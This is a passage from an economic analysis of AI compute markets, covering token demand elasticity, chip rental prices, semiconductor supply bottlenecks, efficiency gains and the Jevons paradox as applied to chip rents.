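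### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

How far a shortage raises the price of compute depends on the elasticity of demand. Economists have measured this elasticity for tokens, mostly with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. OpenRouter handles a little under 1% of all language-model inference, according to Nagle and Yue (2025).

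Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared companies that offer the same open-weight model at different prices, so the price differences don't reflect differences in model quality. They found that when one company's price falls by 1%, its token sales rise by about 1.1%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7% to 1.5%. Some of that increase occurs because OpenRouter's software automatically sends requests to companies that charge less.

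Much of it must also come from customers switching between companies, which doesn't add to total demand. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, at least over days and weeks. It could be larger over years, because firms take time to find uses for cheaper AI.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) tried to measure how demand for each model responds to its own price. List prices hardly ever change, so Lisk grouped models by company and tier and used changes in each group's average price instead. The estimated elasticity was 0.78, but it rose to 1.10 when Lisk assumed a smaller total market, so the true value could be above or below one.

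A larger price change came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models for 19 days. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports the results:

| Model | Price cut for most of the period | Tokens used per day | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times as many | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times as many | 1.9 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times as many | – |

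These elasticities are probably too high as well. About three quarters of the market share that Luna and Terra gained came from other companies' models, and most of the rest came from other OpenAI models. All three models had also launched less than three weeks before the discounts, so their use might have grown anyway. When the discount on Luna and Terra ended, their price doubled, but their average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount.

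Demand for chips is even less sensitive to rents than demand for tokens is to token prices, because rent is only part of what a token costs. At a lab with an 80% margin, chips account for 20 cents of each dollar of sales. If rents double and the lab passes on the increase, its prices rise by 20%. With a token elasticity of one, customers then buy 17% fewer tokens, so the lab's use of chips also falls by only 17%, an elasticity of about 0.25 with respect to rents. A company that sells an open-weight model at cost would have to double its prices and would sell half as many tokens.

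The elasticity determines how severe a shortage it would take to make the rent of an H100 rise ninefold, to $28.54:

| Elasticity of demand for compute | How far demand must outgrow supply |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3 times |
| 1 | 9 times |
| 2 | 86 times |

The first row overstates how easily rents could rise ninefold. As rents rise, chips make up more of the price of a token, and customers respond more strongly to each further increase. At nine times today's rent, the chips needed to produce tokens that now sell for $1 would cost $1.85. These estimates also leave out demand for training compute. Even so, a fairly small shortage could easily double or triple rents for a while.

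### What would expensive compute change?

Uses that earn little per chip-hour would disappear first. The million tokens that cost 86 cents to produce in the earlier example would cost $7.93 at a rent of $28.54 an hour. Serving someone who uses 600,000 tokens a month on a free chatbot would cost the provider $4.76 a month instead of 51 cents, and advertising probably wouldn't cover the higher cost. Dwarkesh expects AI-generated short videos to be among the uses that disappear, since they take a lot of chip time and each is worth very little.

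People who pay little per token for AI wouldn't necessarily stop using it if compute prices rose. Demirer and colleagues found that people using AI for translation paid an average of 17 cents per million tokens read, while people using it to improve search rankings paid $1.40. The translation users mostly use small models, which need little chip time. If chip rents rose ninefold and the price of those models rose in proportion, translation users would pay about $1.50, roughly what the search-ranking users already pay.

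Expensive compute would also favour better models. Dwarkesh bases this on the Alchian–Allen effect, named after two American economists. When the same fixed cost is added to a good product and a mediocre one, the good one becomes relatively cheaper. Shipping a crate of apples costs the same whatever their quality, so distant customers tend to buy the best. With AI, the chip's rent plays the part of the shipping cost. Suppose two models each take one chip-hour to do a job, and their makers add fees of $4 and $1:

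| | Rent of $3 | Rent of $28 |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | $7 | $32 |
| Ordinary model | $4 | $29 |
| Extra cost of the better model | 75% | 10% |

The difference is $3 in both columns, but a customer already paying $29 will hardly notice it. The effect is stronger if the ordinary model also wastes compute and needs two chip-hours for the job. It then costs $7 at the low rent, the same as the better model, and $57 at the high rent. At the high rent, the better model's maker could raise its fee from $4 to almost $29 without losing the customer.

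Higher rents reward the model that does the most useful work per chip-hour, which on simple jobs may be a small one.

The lab with the best model would have a further advantage, because its rivals would need much more money to catch up. Training on 20,000 H100s for 100 days takes 48 million chip-hours, which cost about $148 million at $3.08 an hour and $1.4 billion at $28.54. An established lab can pay out of revenue and may still have older contracts at low rates, while a start-up has to raise the whole amount from investors before it has sold anything.

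Another of Dwarkesh's readers objected that Chinese open-weight models weaken this argument, because they offer increasingly similar services for much less money. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models are about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same test scores. Customers were slow to switch in 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at six times the price, according to Nagle and Yue. By July 2026, Chinese models handled 46% of the tokens that American companies used there, according to Forkast, citing CNBC. OpenAI then cut Luna's list price by about 80% and Terra's by 20%, but did not change the price of Sol, its strongest GPT-5.6 model (Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026)).

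Open-weight models threaten AI labs' margins more than chip rents, because running them also takes chips. If anyone could download a model that did an engineer's job on one H100, no lab could charge much for such a model. Employers would compete directly for the chips, so more of the gain would go to chip owners. Open-weight models would lower rents if they did the same work with less compute, or if they took so much revenue from frontier labs that the labs had to spend less on training.

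### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Predictions of lasting scarcity have a poor record. In the best-known example, which Dwarkesh raises, the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon in 1980 that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. They fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576. High prices had encouraged mining companies to produce more and manufacturers to use less or find substitutes. Dwarkesh notes that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

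Dwarkesh guesses that compute differs from metals because its supply responds much less to price and buyers have fewer substitutes. The point about supply is plausible for the next few years because chip factories take so long to build. The point about substitutes is weaker, because AI companies can use better software instead of more chips, much as manufacturers replaced copper cable with glass fibre. Better software has already multiplied the number of tokens a chip produces.

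The length of the bet matters as much as the commodity. A bet in mid-2023 that H100 rental prices would keep rising would have lost within about a year. The same bet on one-year contracts in October 2025 would have been 38% ahead by March 2026.

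## How fast can the supply of compute grow?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of that growth comes from switching factory capacity from phone and laptop chips to AI chips, and the capacity left to switch is limited. Once it runs out, growth will probably slow to about 1.7-fold a year.

### Three sources of growth

Dwarkesh estimates that AI compute grows threefold a year. Better chips multiply it by 1.4, new factories by 1.2, and AI's rising share of the most advanced factories' output by 1.8, for a combined factor of about 3.

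Epoch AI's figure for growth in chip sales is lower, at 2.5-fold, down from about sixfold in 2023. If Dwarkesh is right about chips and factories, AI's rising share contributed only a factor of about 1.5. Growth may have slowed further since, but according to Epoch AI the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had not appeared in the company's sales figures by July.

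The stock of AI chips has grown faster than sales. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. This was possible because sales had surged so recently that more computing power was bought in 2025 than in all earlier years combined. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, and its annual growth will then approach 2.5-fold.

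Dwarkesh's 1.4 for better chips has to mean computation per unit of silicon, since a chip that is twice as fast because it is twice as large also takes up twice as much factory output. *Compute Forecast*, from the AI forecasting project AI 2027, estimates 1.35 a year on this measure. The B200 fell well short of that. It came two years after the H100 and is 2.25 times as fast at 16-bit computation, but it contains two large pieces of silicon instead of one, so each piece is only 1.125 times as fast. The B200 gains more with shorter numbers, but AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little or no room to go further, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Rubin should gain more per piece because it uses a finer manufacturing process.

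The factor of 1.2 for new factories depends on EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on Dwarkesh's March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030, when about 700 should exist in total. If output rises steadily, there were about 275 at the end of 2025. The total then grows by 25% in 2026 and 17% in 2030, with an average growth factor of 1.2 a year over the period. Dwarkesh may well have taken his figure from the same interview, so this calculation mainly checks his arithmetic.

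### Taking wafers from phones and laptops

Nearly all leading AI chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which prints them on silicon discs called wafers. Its N3 process, previously used mainly for phone and laptop chips, became the standard for new AI chips in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), estimates that AI will use just under 60% of N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

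Raising AI's share of wafers from 60% to 86% gives it 1.43 times as many. Even a 100% share would give it only 1.67 times as many, so a factor of 1.8 is no longer possible on this process. The table below still uses Dwarkesh's 1.4 and 1.2 from 2027 on, with AI taking all of N3 in 2028 and no chips being retired.

| Year | AI's share of N3 wafers | Growth in yearly chip output | Stock at year's end (million H100-equivalents) | Growth in stock |
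|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 2.5× | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 86% | 2.4× | 134 | 2.5× |
| 2028 | 100% | 2.0× | 290 | 2.2× |
| 2029 | 100% | 1.7× | 550 | 1.9× |
| 2030 | 100% | 1.7× | 1,000 | 1.8× |

The slowdown could come later than this, because N3 is only part of the world's advanced capacity. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the wafers made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes, which include N3 and the generation before it. EUV machines could also support more AI chips. Printing the chips for one gigawatt of data centres occupies 3.5 machines for a year, so the 20 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expected in 2026 would occupy about 70, less than a quarter of those in use.

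AI companies can't simply take the remaining advanced wafers, because moving a chip to another process means redesigning it, older processes yield less computation per wafer, and phone makers are already moving to N2, the successor to N3. Still, AI's share of advanced wafers could keep rising after 2027, though more slowly than before. I would treat 1.7-fold as a reasonable estimate of growth once that share can no longer rise, and 2029 as an early date for that to happen.

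Phone makers may give up some wafers sooner, because expensive memory is raising the price of phones and hurting sales. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would be enough to make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, or 1.5 million of Google's TPUs. Those chips would also need memory and packaging.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

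ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver an EUV machine. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, including delivery, installation and tuning. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML aimed to have the capacity to make 90 machines a year by 2025, and doubted that customers would want so many. ASML now makes fewer than that, so some of today's shortage may exist because chipmakers ordered too few machines.

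TSMC's N3 output reached 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 but still fell short of demand, according to *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail). TSMC doesn't have enough cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines, and Chiam and colleagues expected this shortage to keep TSMC from meeting demand for two years. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. A new advanced factory takes four to five years to reach full production, including permits. Such a factory cost about $20 billion in 2023, up from $7 billion in 2017, according to BCG Henderson Institute's *Computing Power Lessons* (2024).

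Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* estimates that demand for the most advanced wafers is 110% to 120% of capacity. A proportional shortage of AI compute would raise its price by 46% to 107% if its elasticity of demand were 0.25. Samsung and Intel can make up some of the wafer shortfall. Samsung already has orders for two of Tesla's AI chips, though Tesla is also having TSMC make them.

The next stage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the version arriving in 2026 needs nearly four times as much. Rubin also carries 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell chips. Memory makers are expanding, and TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast Summary Q3 2025 Update* (2025) projects that DRAM, the type of memory that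 includes HBM, will grow from 16% of the world's wafers to nearly 21% by 2030.

In 2026, high prices didn't necessarily draw more production into HBM, because ordinary memory had become so expensive that it earned its makers about as much as HBM did under existing contracts, or more. Weak sales of phones and PCs would free some capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer sales would release memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM takes three times the wafer area per bit, so the freed wafers could meet only about 27% of that demand. Their main forecast is that consumer sales will fall by 10% to 15%.

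TSMC then joins the processor and its memory in a single package, mostly with a technique called CoWoS. Capacity for this packaging grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC can also outsource packaging to firms such as Amkor, and Intel offers a rival technique. Chiam and colleagues think packaging capacity is still tight but easing, partly because TSMC has no reason to build more than it needs for the wafers it can supply.

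Finished chips need a building and electricity. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, and a large power plant has historically taken two to six. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh in an interview that construction was running late at several cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The companies are trying to prevent further delays. Google, for example, spent part of its 2026 budget on deposits for power turbines due in 2028 and 2029.

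When power is late, chips sit in warehouses. Nobody publishes a count of these chips, but Epoch AI estimates that of the equivalent of 20 million H100s sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the usual delay between sale and use is three months, and 12 million if it is six. Much of the gap between chips sold and chips running is chips in transit or being installed, so it overstates the number stranded without power. The delay slows long-run growth in running compute only if it lengthens.

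### Which shortage matters most?

Chiam and colleagues think wafers and memory are the main limits in 2026. Dylan Patel said much the same in March. He said the main limit was packaging in 2023, then power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, and is now wafers and memory. He expects it to be EUV machines between 2028 and 2030. Epoch AI instead concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on chip production in 2025, because AI companies used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year but only a small share of advanced wafers. Both views of 2025 could be right if finished chips then had to wait for power.

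Cleanrooms may continue to limit chipmaking for the rest of the decade. LongPort, an investment platform, quotes Patel as saying that they are the biggest bottleneck "this year and next" and will still be a constraint from 2028 to 2030.

EUV machines are likely to become a limit gradually. If all 700 machines expected by 2030 printed AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year, ten times the amount added in 2026. If yearly additions keep growing by 50% a year, roughly the rate Patel expected for 2027, they will reach about 100 gigawatts in 2030, half of that maximum. AI companies would then be competing for EUV capacity with makers of almost every other advanced chip.

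### Could the world run short of tokens?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compares the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people might want. To estimate supply, it assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which are Blackwell chips in racks of 72, run Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters. There were 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, and they provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

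A rack has to do arithmetic and fetch data from memory. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Suppose B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. On an ideal GB200 rack, serving them all takes

time = max(1.5 · B, 869 + 0.5 · B) milliseconds

The first term is the arithmetic, and the second is the memory traffic. The rack needs 869 milliseconds to read the whole model from memory 1,000 times, once per output token, and all users share those reads. With 100 users, the job takes 919 milliseconds and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, it produces about 667,000. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, so adding users makes each of them wait longer without raising the rack's output.

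Epoch AI also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. It then fitted its calculation to 111 real test runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. This lowered its estimate for a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second, and for all the racks together to 20 billion. Longer requests reduce that total to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for coding agents, and to 500 million with 128,000.

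The study projects that this capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand is harder to measure. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and one estimate for all companies was about 5 billion. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year, but they probably include input tokens. If eight tokens in nine are input, the world was producing about 560 million output tokens a second, one thirty-sixth of what the racks could supply for short requests. If demand kept growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand would catch up with capacity in a little over three years.

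The surplus may already be gone for coding agents. Epoch AI used reported token use at Meta and spending limits at Apple to estimate demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much. Its estimate was 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, compared with a capacity of 500 million for the longest requests. The top of that range is probably too high, because it assumes every such engineer spends the $300 a day that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend.

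The tenfold growth is also an imperfect measure of demand. Token prices fell over the period, so customers bought some of the extra tokens only because they were cheaper. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens were, and a small model needs far less chip time than Kimi K2.6. The supply estimate leaves out 60% of the world's AI compute, but it also assumes that no chips are used for training. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

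Later data suggest that the supply of compute for agents is growing faster than the study assumed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November finding that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agentic capacity accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which matter a great deal for long requests. The faster growth narrows the gap with tenfold demand growth but doesn't close it.

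Epoch AI expected a compute shortage to raise the price of tokens from the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. The price of renting chips rose until October, but Anthropic cut the price of its best model, so the forecast has been more accurate for chips than for tokens.

### Labs can outgrow the world for a while

Frontier labs don't have to wait for world supply to grow, because they can take a larger share of it. By Epoch AI's median estimates, five of them used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025:

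| Lab | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 |
| SpaceX's AI business | 0.62 |

That is 38% to 51% of the compute running at the time, depending on the delay between sale and use. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generators, and social media recommendation systems.

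OpenAI and Anthropic together had about a fifth of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year, reaching 36% after two years and 84% after five. If the world's compute only doubles each year, they would need all of it in a little over two years. To gain share, they have to outbid other renters, and Epoch AI considers them the most likely cause of the rise in compute rents in early 2026.

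After that, the labs' compute could grow only as fast as the industry's. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 49% more performance than the year before. Together these increase compute 2.5-fold a year, the same rate Epoch AI finds in chip sales. Fourfold growth would require spending to rise 2.7-fold a year. The industry would have to go from spending $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of current world GDP. Money is already tight. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed capital spending at five large cloud companies on course to overtake their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026.

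### Do larger projects take longer?

In an earlier essay, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow even if investors had enough money, because larger expansions involve slower kinds of construction.

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
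| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds roughly a year to construction time. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will pay for one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next, so longer construction means fewer steps per decade. If the trend at the time of Epoch AI's estimate had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer construction times delay this to about 2035.

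The argument is weaker if investors don't wait, and in 2026 they often didn't. Google, for example, paid its turbine deposits to meet demand it expected two or three years later. Construction can also go much faster than usual. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Growth in the largest sites shows no sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. But most of these sites needed only chips, buildings and power. The long delays in the table come when the industry needs new chip factories, as it is now starting to.

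### Growth after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that a shortage of money will cause a sharper slowdown. The compute of the chip systems that train frontier models grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while their cost rose 2.35-fold a year. If costs keep rising at that rate, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If budgets stop growing, compute per system will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov expects a 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028, and a second increase of that size would then take until about 2050.

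One reader of the essay estimated compute growth from chip production instead of spending, multiplying 1.3-fold annual growth in production by a 1.2-fold annual gain from better hardware to get 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. The reader also pointed out that chipmakers' profit margins would shrink if investment slowed, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that this could happen only once and would save less than three years.

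These forecasts have similar growth rates but opposite implications for price. Suppose demand at a given price doubles every year and its price elasticity is 0.5. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year, the price per unit of computation falls by 36% a year, but if supply grows 1.7-fold, the price rises by 38%. Compute could therefore become much more expensive if supply slows because factories are full. But if supply slows because AI is earning too little and investors hold back, demand has slowed too, and compute could get cheaper even with supply growing only 1.4-fold.

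### How quickly have suppliers responded?

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is hardly slower than between 2012 and 2020, when it grew 600,000-fold, an average of 5.3-fold a year. The growth has continued despite predictions that it would end. In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that it couldn't last because training was expensive and AI chips were scarce.

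In 2024, BCG Henderson Institute modelled supply and demand and found that a lasting shortage was far from obvious, even under optimistic assumptions about AI use. The 2026 shortage is evidence against that forecast but doesn't refute it, because the shortage may be temporary.

Some suppliers have responded very quickly, as the fivefold increase in packaging shows. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the second quarter. It shipped 65% more chips, and they were more powerful. CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Companies can move this fast when the factories upstream have spare capacity. These gains are weaker evidence of how fast total supply can grow, because Broadcom's extra chips may have used wafers that another AI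 company wanted.

Chip factories have been much slower to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. Alderson, a software developer who writes about the industry, expects shortages to get worse through 2027 and ease in 2028, when many new factories are due to open.

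## Do more efficient models make compute cheaper or dearer?

More efficient models get more useful work out of each chip, which makes a chip-hour worth more, but they also reduce the number of chips needed for the same work. Chip rents rise if customers respond to cheaper AI by spending more on it in total, and fall if they spend less. In 2026 rents rose while models became more efficient, but demand was also growing for other reasons. By autumn, customers' spending had almost stopped rising even as token prices fell.

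### Token prices fell while rents rose

Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, calculates an effective price for AI by dividing what its American customers pay for it by the number of tokens they use. This price fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). In late October, *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) put the fall at 48% from a late-February peak of $1.22. Ramp's lead economist then reported a further 21% drop in a single month (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

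Silicon Data's token index, which covers a wider range of models, doubled in about half a year to a peak of $2.07 in late May, then fell 69% to $0.65 by 21 November. The index is an average price, and it probably rose because customers were moving to more expensive models. Fortune (2026) misread the doubling as a rise in spending. On this measure, token prices and chip rents both rose in the spring. In the summer token prices fell while B200 rents kept rising, and by the start of December those rents were 80% higher than in April on SemiAnalysis' index.

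Both indices fell partly because the labs cut prices and partly because customers switched sellers or models. In early September, Ramp's customers paid 90 cents per million tokens at Anthropic and 48 cents at OpenAI, so a customer who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI lowered the average. Many also moved to cheaper models from the same lab. Frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% in about a month, and Roytburg reports that some companies had begun to steer staff away from them by default.

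Ramp's index draws on transactions at more than 85,000 businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Tunguz (2026) points out in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that the index misses direct deals with large companies and sales through cloud marketplaces, where Anthropic earns nearly half its revenue.

The two trends alone don't establish Phillips's conclusion of 30 November that AI costs more to provide than customers pay for it and that the gap is widening, because chips were also producing more tokens per hour. Tunguz compares a 48% rise in rents at the smaller GPU clouds over the past year with a 43% fall in token prices. With those changes, a lab that rents all its chips would need 2.6 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. Efficiency was well ahead of that pace early in the year, since Anthropic's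 inference margin nearly doubled while rents were climbing. The summer's price cuts may have reversed some of that margin gain.

### Where efficiency comes from

The chip time a token takes depends mostly on how many of the model's parameters the chip uses. Labs can therefore save compute by training a smaller model to the same quality, with better data or with a larger model's answers as examples. They can also make the model sparse by dividing it into many parts, called experts, and using only a few for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 5% of them does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion, although all trillion parameters still take up memory.

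Lower-precision arithmetic saves chip time on any model. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data a chip reads by three quarters, but it can make the answers worse.

Caching matters most for agents. A coding agent sends the model its whole history again at every step, and the provider can store the results of processing the old part and reuse them. Cached tokens cost up to 90% less. If nine tenths of an agent's input gets the full discount, its average input token costs 81% less, even if the list price stays the same. A co-founder of OpenRouter told Phillips that longer agent sessions had helped lower average token prices for this reason.

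Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks the biggest gains come from designing the model, the software and the chip together. In his illustration, doubling the efficiency of each of three layers separately gives an eightfold gain, while optimising all three together can give a hundredfold gain. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that sized its models' experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. The same models run poorly on Google's TPUs (龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, a Chinese account of his June 2026 interview).

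### How fast is efficiency improving?

Estimates range from almost nothing to sixtyfold a year, largely because researchers hold different things constant.

| Estimate | What stays constant | Yearly fall in price or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence* | The model itself | 7% |
| Zhu | The capability of the models on sale | 40% (1.7-fold) |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress* | A benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
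| Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* | A benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Dylan Patel | The quality of the output | About 60-fold |

Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. That was an extreme case; costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on games. Costs fell fastest for newly reached scores, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years, perhaps because the first lab to reach a score can charge extra until others catch up.

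Zhu measured something closer to an official price index by joining 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, sellers hardly changed the prices of existing models. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that were better than the old ones and cost about the same. The 40% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, and the whole fall came in 2025. Zhu found no fall in the first seven months of 2026, when rents were climbing, though the data don't rule out a modest one.

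The price of the cheapest model that passes a test falls much faster than the price of the typical model on sale, which explains much of the gap. A lab can also train a small model on questions that resemble the test, so that it matches a larger model's score but not its usefulness. Zhu found signs of such contamination in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. A newer model may also use more tokens to do the same job. When Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task, the data were too limited to establish any decline.

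A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the cost of work in production includes retries, checking and a person's approval, which don't get thirteen times cheaper each year.

None of these figures measures efficiency directly, because prices also reflect rents and margins. Prices fall faster than efficiency improves if a lab sells at a loss to win customers, and more slowly if rents rise while margins hold steady. For chip rents, the relevant rate of efficiency improvement is the average across the work people actually buy, and most customers don't keep buying 2025-quality answers at a thirteenth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues note that much recent progress on benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

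### What efficiency does to the rent

Suppose that better models and software multiply the useful output of every chip by e (an ordinary variable here, unrelated to the mathematical constant). The available compute C then produces e·C units of output, which could be finished programming jobs. Let q be the price of one unit, and let ε now stand for the elasticity of demand for AI output, where earlier it described demand for compute. Customers buy exactly what the chips produce when

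q = (A / (e·C))^(1/ε)

A chip-hour yields e units, each worth q, so competing renters bid its price up to p = e·q. Substituting for q gives

p = A^(1/ε) · C^(−1/ε) · e^(1 − 1/ε)

The exponent on e is positive when ε is above 1, so efficiency raises the rent. It is negative when ε is below 1, and efficiency then lowers the rent. With A and C unchanged, a fourfold improvement has these effects:

| Elasticity ε | Price of a unit of output | Chip rent | H100 that rented for $3.08 |
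|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falls by half | Doubles | $6.16 |
| 1 | Falls to a quarter | Unchanged | $3.08 |
| 0.5 | Falls to a sixteenth | Falls to a quarter | $0.77 |

Suppose a more efficient model produces four times as much output per chip-hour. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, customers will buy four times as much output once its price halves, so each chip-hour earns twice as much. Tokens can therefore get cheaper while chips get more expensive, as in mid-2026. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers have less use for the extra output, and the price must fall to a sixteenth of its old level before they buy it all. Each chip-hour then earns a quarter of what it did before.

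The result depends on labs passing the savings on to customers. If labs kept their prices unchanged, customers would buy no more, and the labs would need only a quarter as many chips for inference, whatever the value of ε. A price war between labs therefore tends to support chip rents, even though it hurts the labs.

### Jevons and the price of coal

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine cut the amount of coal needed for each task. People had found many new uses for the cheaper steam power. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. When the rebound is larger than the original saving, they call it the Jevons paradox.

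If suppliers can provide any amount of compute at a fixed rent, an efficiency gain of e multiplies the amount that customers want by e^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity of demand. A fourfold gain therefore quadruples the use of chips at an elasticity of 2 and halves it at 0.5. Mines could dig more coal, so extra tonnage met much of the rebound in demand. When chips are scarce, the rebound raises their rent instead.

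Coal is a poor guide to AI. Epoch AI points out that in modern energy markets, most studies find the rebound in energy use too small to cancel out the energy saved. Using water more efficiently has often led people to use more of it, while drivers of more efficient cars have mostly just spent less on fuel.

### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier V3. DeepSeek had trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, and V3 performed at least as well as Meta's largest Llama 3. Many commentators concluded that labs would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied by citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.

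Epoch AI argued soon afterwards that the saving was not very unusual. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level had been falling by a factor of about three each year, so a tenfold saving amounted to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold over the previous decade, while algorithms improved.

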